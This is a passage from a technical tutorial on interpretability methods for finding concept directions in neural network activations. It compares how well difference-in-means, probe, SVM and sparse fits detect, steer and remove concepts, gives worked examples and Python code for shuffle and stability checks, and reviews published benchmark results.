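The correct sensitivity result is also known for the artificial birds. A network can recognise each class only by its defining part, so moving the activation towards that part should consistently raise or consistently lower the class score. Pahde and colleagues obtained this result in all three networks they tested when they used the difference in means, but only in ResNet-18 when they used classifier directions.

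A two-coordinate example in the paper shows how a classifier's direction can give the wrong sensitivity. The network separates two classes along $(1, -1)$, and the concept shifts activations along $(1, 1)$. These directions are at right angles, so the true sensitivity is zero. The difference in means gives zero, while the classifier's direction gives a positive or negative value, depending on the angle of the unrelated noise.

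A more practical test used the directions to stop networks from relying on an artificial concept, either the timestamp or the brightness. Each network was trained further with a penalty on the squared directional derivative along the fitted direction, then tested on images that all had the artificial concept. A network that still relied on the concept would misclassify many of them.

| Direction | ResNet-18, timestamp | ResNet-18, brightness | EfficientNet, timestamp | EfficientNet, brightness |
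|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54% | 48% | 55% | 46% |
| Squared error, L1 penalty | 54% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Squared error, L2 penalty | 55% | 67% | 55% | 49% |
| Logistic regression | 60% | 74% | 54% | 48% |
| Support vector machine | 59% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Difference in means | 73% | 67% | 61% | 61% |

The difference in means gives the best correction in three of the four cases, but it sometimes reduces accuracy on clean images. For ResNet-18 with timestamps, clean accuracy falls from 84% to 76% with the difference in means and to 82% with the support vector machine. The difference in means probably includes some of what the network legitimately uses to recognise melanoma, since only melanoma images had a timestamp in the training data.

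The two squared-error fits are especially relevant to sparse directions because both are pooled and they differ only in the penalty. Their results are never more than two points apart, which suggests that an L1 penalty on raw activations neither helps nor harms. This evidence is thin because there are only four cases, and neither fit had much effect in three of them.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

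The tests of representation don't show whether the later layers respond to the direction. The directional derivative introduced by Kim and colleagues tests this with the least compute, by measuring the response to a very small step. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed it for a "dog" direction and all 1,000 classes of ResNet-50. A step along the direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time and those of most other classes about 50% of the time, as expected if the concept is irrelevant to them. In several late layers, the dog breeds didn't stand out from the other classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to poor alignment with the concept rather than poor separability, which is another reason not to choose a layer by accuracy alone.

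Larger edits either add the direction or project it out. Adding it requires a strength, and a direction can look useless because the strength was too low, or because it was so high that the output became nonsense. Projecting it out involves no strength. If the concept changes the activation by $p$ and $v$ has length 1, the change that remains afterwards is

$$p - (v \cdot p)\,v.$$

This is zero only if $v$ is parallel to $p$. If their cosine is 0.8, the remaining change still has 60% of its original length, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$.

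However, removing the concept completely can disturb inputs that never had it. In the shared-noise example, an input without the concept might have the activation $(2, 2)$, where both values reflect its brightness. Projecting out the difference in means, $(1, 0)$, removes the concept completely but also changes this activation to $(0, 2)$, which erases one of the two values that reflect brightness.

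Projecting out the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, leaves $(2, 2)$ unchanged but turns the concept's change of $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, 0.5)$, which later layers would process as extra brightness. This causes no damage but removes the concept badly, while projecting out the difference in means removes the concept well but causes damage. A test that measures only damage or only removal will therefore favour one of them.

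Projection also sets every input's score to zero, and inputs without the concept may normally have a quite different score. If their average score is $m$, a gentler edit is

$$a + (m - v \cdot a)\,v,$$

which gives every input the score $m$ and leaves a typical input without the concept almost unchanged.

### Collateral damage and recovery in vision models

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen ways of finding a direction by projecting each resulting direction out of the activations. It used the final activations of large vision models, which have 768 coordinates, and a small classifier trained on top of them for each task. The "network's response" in these tests is therefore the response of one or two layers.

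One task uses CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The classifier predicts whether the person is a man, and the concepts are 39 other attributes, such as wearing a hat or having a moustache. For each attribute, they fitted directions to about 500 images with it and 500 without. They define collateral damage as how much projecting out the direction lowers the classifier's accuracy on images without the attribute. These are the results for DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels.

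| Measure on CelebA | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection AUC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Collateral damage (percentage points) | 0.02 | 0.35 | 15.3 |
| Highest cosine with another attribute's direction | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

Much of the damage from projecting out the difference in means probably comes from the examples. In the training set, 99.96% of the people with a moustache and 99.8% of those wearing a necktie are men. The difference in means between photographs with and without a moustache therefore includes a large difference between men and women, and projecting it out removes information the classifier needs. The cosines fit this explanation, since directions that share this gender difference would be similar to one another.

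Better matching would probably reduce the damage. Zaigrajew and colleagues had this problem with pictures of birds on land or water, where directions meant for the background represented the kind of bird instead. They solved it by comparing birds of the same kind on different backgrounds. For faces, this would mean comparing men with and without moustaches. The projection may also add to the damage by setting scores to zero instead of to their usual level.

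Projecting out a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output does no damage, so low collateral damage is not evidence that a direction represents the concept. In 768 dimensions, removing a random direction typically changes an activation by about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 3.6%, of its length, so a random direction should score almost perfectly on collateral damage.

One method in the comparison weights SAE features by how well each separates the images on its own. Its average damage was only 0.01 points, but the cosine between each attribute's direction and that of some other attribute averaged 1.00 after rounding, so the directions can't be specific to their attributes.

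To measure whether projection actually removes a concept, one needs the same input with and without it. Zaigrajew and colleagues created such pairs by writing a word across photographs in transparent letters. They used SigLIP, a vision model trained to match images with text, which is easily misled by writing. When the word "husky" was written across pictures of cats, the classifier's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. The remaining steering error is the share of this loss that persists after the direction has been projected out:

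$$\frac{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on watermarked images after projection}}{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on watermarked images before projection}}.$$

A value of 0 means full recovery, and 1 means that projection achieved nothing.

| Remaining steering error | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Husky" on cats | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
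| "Church" on goldfish | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Glass blur | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The difference in means did very badly on faces but is clearly the best method for both watermarks. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this reversal to the data, arguing that optimised classifiers disentangle concepts in complex real images but overfit in simpler settings. But they also changed the measure, using damage to images without the concept for faces and recovery of images with the concept for watermarks. All three methods caused little or no collateral damage on the watermark tasks. The shared-noise example produces the same reversal without any change in the data, so we can't tell from their results whether the data or the measure explains it.

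The methods also differed in their use of pairs. The watermark directions come from 500 pairs of the same image with and without the writing, so the difference in means is the average effect of the writing. The support vector machine and logistic regression pooled these images, so their directions could also cancel differences between photographs. Fitting either classifier's loss to the pairs would show how much of that classifier's steering error comes from pooling.

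The watermark results also depend on very few images. The test set has 50 cats, so a loss of 16 points is eight images. An error of 0.11 means that about one cat is still misclassified after projection, and errors of 0.39 and 0.49 mean that three or four are. The goldfish test supports the same conclusion, but its watermark affects only six images.

A direction that detects a corruption may not help undo it, and blur is an especially clear example. All three directions perfectly distinguished blurred images from clean ones, but projecting them out recovered at most 9% of the lost accuracy. Blur probably either destroys information that editing the activation can't restore, or shifts the activations of different images in different directions.

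Zaigrajew and colleagues used an L2 penalty for both the support vector machine and logistic regression on raw activations, and an L1 penalty only on SAE features, so their results don't test the sparse margin fit. They nearly isolate the effect of the loss, because both fits are pooled and have the same kind of penalty. On faces, the two fits had the same AUC to two decimals with the vision models DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, and the support vector machine did less damage with all three. But the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the loss seems to matter little here.

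### Language models

The case for using the difference in means in language models goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark studied activations for true and false statements and concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth along a direction, which the difference in means identifies better than other linear probes do. Later work found that truth directions change when the prompt asks the model to judge the statement, so their result may not hold for every prompt.

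*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) later made a much larger comparison. It took 500 concepts from a published list of SAE features and fitted directions to 144 texts per concept, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. To test steering, the researchers added each direction at 14 strengths while the model answered general instructions. A language model then rated whether each answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The researchers chose the strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

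| Method | Detection AUC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First principal component of the positives | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Single SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. The probe's direction steers no better than the first principal component, which barely detects the concept. Wu and colleagues report no score for a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the probe's steering score of 0.098 reflects the concept. Both methods steer far worse than prompting the model for the concept.

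Two features of the design complicate the comparison. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the negative ones. A direction could therefore partly represent the difference in style between the two models, which would help with detection on similar data but not with steering towards the concept. To make detection harder, Wu and colleagues added negative test texts that use a related word in another sense. Even so, a classifier that only counts words reached an AUC of 0.914, so the detection task doesn't require much understanding of the text.

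The probe also has no intercept, which may tilt its direction. Hsu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that probes aren't always so poor at steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that SAE features steer almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. This weakens the claim that SAEs are bad at steering, but it doesn't concern the gap between the difference in means and the probe.

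Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. Braun fitted steering vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat with seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, different prompt types gave clearly different directions that worked about equally well. Braun also found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative activations were well separated along the difference in means. This separation may help predict which behaviours can be steered, even though the AUC in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues didn't predict which method would steer best.

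Wu and colleagues also leave out the sparse margin fit, as do Pahde and colleagues. The closest test is Pahde and colleagues' fit with an L1 penalty, which uses squared error instead of a margin loss and does not use pairs. In the work described so far, the only evidence on how sparse margin vectors affect behaviour comes from Schut and colleagues, who amplified chess concepts but did not compare the results with those from a logistic probe or a random direction.

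### A test protocol

The following protocol works for any fitted direction. It needs test inputs that were not used to fit the direction or to choose the layer and penalty, and a separate set of inputs for choosing the steering strength.

The first test uses edited inputs. For "horse", one set of pairs differs only in whether there is a horse, and another only in whether there is a pasture. Dividing the average change in score for each set by the standard deviation of the scores makes different directions comparable. If removing the pasture changes the score about as much as removing the horse, the direction is not a horse direction, however accurate it is. When editing isn't possible, photographs of horses in unusual places can serve the same purpose.

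The next step is to refit the direction with shuffled labels. For paired data, shuffling means swapping the two members of randomly chosen pairs, which reverses the sign of their difference vectors. The function below uses `fit`, `choose_C` and `pair_ordering` from the section on the margin fit.

```python
def shuffle_check(D_train, D_val, D_test, repeats=99, seed=0):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
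    def score(A, V, T):
        return pair_ordering(fit(A, choose_C(A, V))[0], T)
    def swap(D):                            # swap members of random pairs
        return D * rng.choice([-1, 1], size=(len(D), 1))
    real = score(D_train, D_val, D_test)
    null = [score(swap(D_train), swap(D_val), swap(D_test))
            for _ in range(repeats)]
    p = (1 + sum(x >= real for x in null)) / (1 + repeats)
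    return real, null, p
```

The function chooses $C$ again for every shuffle, because searching for a good penalty can produce a high score by chance. It also swaps members within test pairs. If the test pairs kept their true order, a very clean concept could fail the check. Such a concept's difference vectors are nearly the same, so a small majority of unswapped training pairs would be enough to recover the true direction and order every test pair correctly.

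With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.01. A small $p$ shows that the positives differ consistently from the negatives. That difference could still be the pasture, so this check can't replace the edited inputs.

A behavioural test edits the activations of inputs with and without the concept, then measures the output for both. This shows whether the edit has the intended effect on inputs with the concept and how much damage it does to the others. A removal test sets every input's score to $m$, the average score of inputs without the concept. For classifier weights, it is worth testing both the weights and their signal pattern, since the pattern may steer better.

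Random directions need an edit of the same size. Projecting out a random direction $u$ in the usual way changes the activation very little, so almost any fitted direction would appear to have a larger effect. A fairer control replaces $a$ with

$$a + (m - v \cdot a)\,u,$$

which moves each activation exactly as far as the real edit does, but along $u$. When adding a direction, use the same strength for $u$ as for $v$, with both scaled to length 1.

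It helps to draw $u$ in more than one way, because fully random vectors mostly point in directions along which activations hardly vary, and the network may respond unusually to them. A more natural direction is the difference between the activations of two random inputs without the concept, scaled to length 1. For a sparse vector, another control is to move its weights to randomly chosen coordinates, keeping their number and sizes the same.

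Directions fitted to shuffled labels are also useful controls for steering, but exactly half of the training pairs should be swapped. If 60 of 100 pairs kept their order and 40 were swapped, the difference in means would still contain a fifth of the true difference, and scaling the vector to length 1 could restore much of the steering effect.

Each control direction should have its own strength, chosen by the same rule and on the same inputs as the real direction's. Otherwise only the real direction benefits from tuning. The real direction should have a larger intended effect than at least 95 of the 99 control directions of each kind, at a strength where its damage to inputs without the concept is acceptable.

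## Testing whether a direction is stable

The tests in the previous section treat the fitted direction as fixed. A fit to another sample of pairs would return a somewhat different vector, and an orientation or list of neurons that changes with the sample is hard to interpret. However, a stable direction is not necessarily faithful to the concept. A fit that ignored the data and always returned the same vector would be stable. A direction for text length would also be very stable if every positive text were longer than its partner.

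### Direction, support and scores

Two refits can agree in their directions (measured by cosine), their supports (Jaccard overlap) or their scores (correlation over new inputs). The level of agreement can differ greatly among the three.

Suppose a concept consists of ten independent signals, each recorded by two nearly identical coordinates with a correlation of 0.98. An L1 fit needs only one coordinate from each pair, and random variation in the sample determines which one it selects. If every choice is a coin toss and all weights are equal, two refits share five of their ten coordinates on average.

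| Compared between two refits | Measure | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on new inputs | correlation | 0.99 |
| Directions | cosine | 0.5 |
| Supports | Jaccard overlap | 0.35 |

Either refit can be used as a detector, but its ten coordinates are only one of 1,024 lists that work about equally well, so the fit doesn't justify publishing them as "the neurons for this concept".

All three measures need a baseline. Two random supports of 80 coordinates share 25 on average in a layer of 256, a Jaccard overlap of 0.19, but less than one in a layer of 16,384. If activations vary mostly along one axis, the scores along two unrelated directions will also correlate strongly, with either sign, because both follow that axis. Refitting to pairs with randomly swapped members, as in the shuffle check, gives the right baseline for a particular layer.

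### Why a fit that drops duplicates is unstable

Theory gives a reason to expect trouble from sparse fits. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that a sparse method cannot also have a strong form of stability, called uniform stability. A method has uniform stability $\beta_n$ if removing any one example from any training set of $n$ examples changes the loss on any possible input by at most $\beta_n$. A useful bound shrinks as $n$ grows. They call a method sparse if it identifies redundant features, so that when two coordinates are identical throughout the training set, at least one of them gets zero weight.

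The sparse margin fit shows how the conflict arises. If 100 pairs all have the difference vector $(1, 1)$, then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both give every pair its full margin at the same L1 norm, and a solver that returns a corner solution picks one of them, say $(1, 0)$. Adding a pair with the difference vector $(0, 1)$ makes $(0, 1)$ the only solution for any $C$ above 0.01. Removing that pair therefore turns the direction by 90 degrees and raises the hinge loss on a pair with the same difference vector from 0 to 1, which is the loss of the zero vector. (If the solver had picked $(0, 1)$, adding $(1, 0)$ would do the same.) The jump would be just as large with a million pairs instead of 100.

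*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) had already reached the same conclusion for the Lasso, which is squared-error regression with an L1 penalty. The Lasso's stability bound is no better than the trivial bound for the same method with half the features, where the trivial bound is the largest error the method can make.

This is a worst-case result. The jump in the example requires an input where the twin coordinates disagree, although they agree on almost all the training data. On typical inputs they would agree, so the scores would hardly change. *Robust Regression and Lasso* also proves that the Lasso's prediction error approaches the best a linear model can achieve as the amount of data grows, so a method can fail this stability test and still predict well.

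Under the theorem, supports can still be stable in some datasets. *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (2020) shows that a fit with a fixed limit on the number of non-zero weights recovers a stable support with high probability, if the signal is strong enough and some further conditions hold. Whether activations meet conditions of this kind is an empirical question. The theorem also doesn't cover fits that set many weights to zero but keep duplicates.

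### Why an L2 penalty helps

With the penalty $\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$, the solution for the 100 identical pairs is $w = (0.5, 0.5)$. At $C = 0.1$, adding the pair $(0, 1)$ moves the solution only to $(0.45, 0.55)$, and the loss on that pair falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

The reason is that the L2 penalty is curved. Moving $w$ a distance $r$ away from the minimum creates a slope of at least $r$ back towards it. One extra pair with difference vector $d$ pulls with a slope of at most $C\|d\|_2$, under the hinge loss or the logistic loss. The solution therefore moves by no more than

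$$\|w_{\text{with}} - w_{\text{without}}\|_2 \le C\,\|d\|_2.$$

Here the limit is 0.1 and the actual movement is 0.07. If $C$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, which keeps the average loss and the penalty in balance, so does the influence of any one pair. The L1 norm has no such curvature. It equals 1 everywhere on the line segment from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, so even a tiny change in the loss can move the solution from one end to the other. Small errors in a coordinate's estimated scale can have the same effect, as in the earlier example where the L1 solution jumped between orthogonal directions.

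The bound applies to the whole vector, and a small $C$ also shortens the vector, so one still has to measure how much its direction varies.

### How much directions vary in practice

The most careful measurements of how much a direction varies come from Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. A concept activation vector depends on which $N$ random examples serve as the negatives. For each $N$ from 10 to 300, they fitted 50 vectors, using the same concept examples but a new random set each time, and summed the variances of the coordinates. They then fitted the curve $a/N + b$ to these sums. The table gives values calculated from the fitted curves for stripes and two other patterns in an early layer of ResNet-50, and for three groups of adjectives in BERT.

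| Fit | ResNet-50, $N = 10$ | ResNet-50, $N = 300$ | BERT, $N = 10$ | BERT, $N = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Hinge loss | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

For vectors of length 1, the total variance equals 1 minus the average cosine between two refits. With 300 random images per fit, two hinge-loss directions for stripes would then still have a cosine of only about 0.5, compared with about 0.97 for two differences in means.

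Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls roughly as $1/N$. They prove this for penalised logistic regression, assuming that the fitted weights converge as $N$ grows. The difference in means follows the rule closely. For the hinge loss on ResNet-50, however, the constant $b$ makes up 98% of the fitted variance at $N = 300$, so adding random images would hardly reduce the variance within the range they tested. Stochastic gradient descent may contribute to this constant, because it processes the examples in random order. In a small network trained on census data, a stronger L2 penalty reduced the variance of logistic directions, as the bound above suggests.

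These figures leave out variation from the concept examples (the positives), which are usually scarcer than the negatives. The variance of a difference in means is the sum of two terms, one that falls as the number of positives grows and one that falls as the number of negatives grows. With 50 of each and equal spread, adding unlimited negatives would only halve the variance. In separate tests, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and found that larger sets also made the direction more stable.

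A score computed from a stable direction can still vary between runs. Kim and colleagues' score for zebras, the share of images whose directional derivative is positive, often stops becoming more stable as $N$ grows. With logistic probes on ResNet-50, its standard deviation falls from 0.07 at $N = 10$ to 0.04 at $N = 300$ and then stays almost level. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images with a derivative at or near zero, whose sign can flip after a tiny change in the direction. They recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores, which makes the variance inversely proportional to the number of runs.

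Zaigrajew and colleagues tracked direction and accuracy as they increased the sample from 10 to 500 images per group. On the face photographs, mean-based directions typically settled at around 300 images per group. The support vector machine and logistic regression were still improving at 500, both in AUC and in how distinct each attribute's direction was from the others. On the watermark images, mean-based directions settled at 50 to 100. The main benchmark uses 500 images per group, so its directions from these two classifiers may still change with more images.

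They measure direction by its cosine with the vector fitted to 500 images, so the curve has to reach 1 at the right-hand edge of the plot, where that vector is compared with itself. If the smaller samples are subsets of the 500 images, the curve also starts too high, because the overlap alone raises the cosine. Even for pure noise, the mean of 300 vectors has a cosine of about 0.77 with the mean of a set of 500 that includes them. Comparing fits to separate samples of equal size avoids both problems.

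In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) measured only accuracy. They trained probes for spam and for dishonesty on 1 to 10 positives, with either equally few negatives or many (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). Averaged over the five best probes, the extra negatives raised the AUC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Doubling the positives with examples written by GPT-4o-mini raised the AUC by 0.026, but a ten- or twentyfold increase made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the generator's style.

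"Reliable" in their title refers to detection, not to the stability of the direction. In the earlier illustration, a concept raised 100 of 16,384 independent coordinates by one standard deviation each. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, the difference in means would detect that concept with an AUC of about 0.89, up from 0.81 with 5 negatives. Two directions fitted this way to separate samples would have a cosine of only 0.03. Both contain the concept, but each consists mostly of its own sampling error, and the two errors are nearly orthogonal in a space with that many dimensions.

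None of these three works measures how much the support of a sparse fit changes from sample to sample.

### Resampling the pairs

When only one dataset is available, the bootstrap imitates new samples by resampling it. It draws $n$ pairs at random, with replacement, from the $n$ available, refits the direction once, and repeats both steps 100 times or more. It should draw whole pairs, for the same reason that a train-test split should keep them together. If several pairs share a template or a person, it should draw whole templates or people instead. If the fit compares every positive with every negative, the bootstrap should resample the two groups separately and then rebuild the pairs.

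Bootstrap refits make a direction look more stable than it is, because they are too similar. In the illustration with 50 positives and 50 negatives, differences in means from two fresh samples have a cosine of about 0.13. Two bootstrap refits of the same sample have a cosine of about 0.54, because both share that sample's error. A bootstrap draw also contains only about 63% of the distinct pairs, which lowers the maximum number of nonzero coordinates in an L1 fit.

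Splitting the pairs at random into two halves and fitting each separately avoids the shared error, but the cosine between the fits is too low because each uses only half the data. For a difference in means, a cosine of $r$ between halves corresponds to $2r/(1+r)$ between two full-size samples. In the illustration, $r$ is 0.07 and the corrected value is 0.13, which is the correct result. The square root of the corrected value, 0.36, estimates the cosine with the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give. Sparse fits have no simple correction because the limit on their support changes with the number of pairs, so the cosine between halves is a conservative estimate for them.

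### Stability selection and its blind spot

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, use half-samples to decide which coordinates to keep. Their method runs the L1 fit on a random half of the data at a range of penalty strengths and records which coordinates have non-zero weights. Repeating this many times gives each coordinate a selection frequency at each strength. The method keeps the coordinates whose highest frequency across strengths reaches a cutoff $\pi$, such as 0.9. With 100 half-samples and the fifteen values of $C$ used earlier, this takes 1,500 fits.

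They tested it on 4,088 gene measurements from 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, which destroyed any relation between the shuffled genes and the outcome. When they chose the Lasso's penalty by predictive accuracy, the Lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. When they instead ranked genes by how often they were selected, four of the six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one. All six did when they also randomly varied the penalty on each gene in each fit.

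Under two assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant coordinates that pass is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p},$$

where $p$ is the number of coordinates and $q$ is the average number that a half-sample selects over all penalty strengths. In an AlphaZero layer, with a cutoff of 0.9 and $q = 50$, this gives $50^2/(0.8 \times 16{,}384) \approx 0.19$. The assumptions are that the fit does no worse than random guessing, which is mild, and that the irrelevant coordinates are exchangeable, so that chance favours none of them over the others. Activations probably violate the second, because their coordinates are correlated in clumps.

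Twins cause a worse problem in practice. In the example with ten signals, each coordinate has a selection frequency of about 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.9 rejects all twenty, although every refit detects the concept. The gene experiment couldn't reveal this kind of failure between real and shuffled genes, because the shuffling also removed the correlation between them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that one can instead count how often a fit selects at least one member of a group of related variables. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) likewise argues that two interchangeable variables should both count as stable, but that they don't belong in the same model. With two signals and two interchangeable variables for each, the natural result is four models of two variables.

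### Changing the fit

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, adds an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty. It gives identical coordinates identical weights, so the theorem on sparse methods does not apply to it. For the 100 pairs above, minimising $\|w\|_1 + \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$ plus the hinge loss gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the additional pair moves it to $(0.45, 0.55)$ at $C = 0.1$, exactly as with the L2 penalty alone. Irrelevant coordinates can still get zero weight. However, the support is larger, the number of pairs no longer limits its size, and there is a second penalty strength to tune. The margin fit also becomes a quadratic program, which takes longer to solve than a linear one.

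Averaging refits has a similar effect. This means scaling each refitted vector to length 1, adding the vectors and rescaling the sum. If two nearly identical features alternate in the support across refits, each ends up with about half the weight. The average is steadier than any single L1 fit, but its support is the union of all the supports, so it may not be sparse. Averaging doesn't help a difference in means, because the average over resamples is roughly the fit to all the data. Averaging over random negative sets doesn't remove errors that come from the positives if every run uses the same positives.

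Another option, which takes less compute, is to select coordinates with an L1 fit and then refit only those with an L2 penalty, which adds almost no time. Zaigrajew and colleagues include a version that keeps 16 SAE features. On faces, with DINOv2, its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.84 for a single L1 fit to the SAE features. The refit stabilizes the weights but not the selection, so each resample has to repeat both steps. Selecting once from all the data and repeating only the refit 200 times would make the support look perfectly stable.

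For steering, the simplest remedy for an unstable direction is to use the difference in means. It needs no tuning and was the most stable fit in both networks in the table above. Sparsity is mainly useful for finding out which coordinates matter, and claims about those coordinates need at least the evidence in the report below.

### A worked report

The function below repeatedly splits the pairs into halves instead of bootstrapping them, for the reasons given above. It uses `fit` from the section on the margin fit. `D` holds the difference vectors, and `X_new` holds the activations of new inputs, scaled the same way.

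```python
def stability_report(D, X_new, C, rounds=100, seed=0):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    rows, chosen = [], []
    for _ in range(rounds):
        halves = np.array_split(rng.permutation(len(D)), 2)
        a, b = [fit(D[h], 2 * C)[0] for h in halves]
        A, B = np.abs(a) > 1e-9, np.abs(b) > 1e-9
        rows.append([
            np.corrcoef(X_new @ a, X_new @ b)[0, 1],     # scores
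            a @ b / np.sqrt((a @ a) * (b @ b)),          # directions
            (A & B).sum() / (A | B).sum()])              # supports
        chosen += [A, B]
    return np.mean(rows, axis=0), np.array(chosen)

def group_frequency(D, chosen, j, r=0.9):
    Z = D / np.maximum(np.sqrt((D ** 2).sum(axis=0)), 1e-12)
    group = np.abs(Z.T @ Z[:, j]) >= r       # coordinates that can replace j
    return np.flatnonzero(group), chosen[:, group].any(axis=1).mean()
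```

The first function doubles $C$ because each half has half as many pairs. If it returns "nan", some fit gave the zero vector because $C$ is too small. The column averages of `chosen` are the selection frequencies. With 100 rounds there are 200 fits, so a frequency of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. All refits should use the same solver and settings, since changing the solver alone can change an unpenalised probe's direction.

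Three plots are worth making:

- the selection frequencies, sorted from highest to lowest, with a second curve from pairs whose members were swapped at random;
- the cosine between halves for increasing numbers of pairs, to see whether it is still rising;
- the scores of the new inputs from one half against their scores from the other.

The following values are made up, but they show how to read the three averages together.

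| Scores | Directions | Supports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | The data determine the coordinates |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.30 | A few large weights recur, and many tiny ones come and go |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.35 | Interchangeable coordinates take turns |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | There are too few pairs, or they have no concept in common |

Results that match the third row don't justify naming individual neurons. In the first plot, the curve has no plateau near 1 and many coordinates have intermediate frequencies, even though the scores from the two halves lie almost on a line. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because every refit orders new pairs about equally well.

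The next step is to run `group_frequency` on the coordinates that the fits select most often. In the example with ten signals, each coordinate has a frequency of about 0.5, but each group of two has a frequency of 1. The report can then list ten groups and state that the data don't distinguish between their members. It should also include the size of each group, since a group of several hundred coordinates will contain a selected one in most fits by chance.

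Even in the first row, the coordinates are only candidates. All the halves come from one dataset, so a confound in the pairs would affect every fit, and the fit could select one twin over the other nearly every time because it happened to do slightly better in this dataset. Before naming a neuron, one should refit on newly collected pairs, preferably from other templates, and then edit that neuron alone to see whether the network's output changes as expected.
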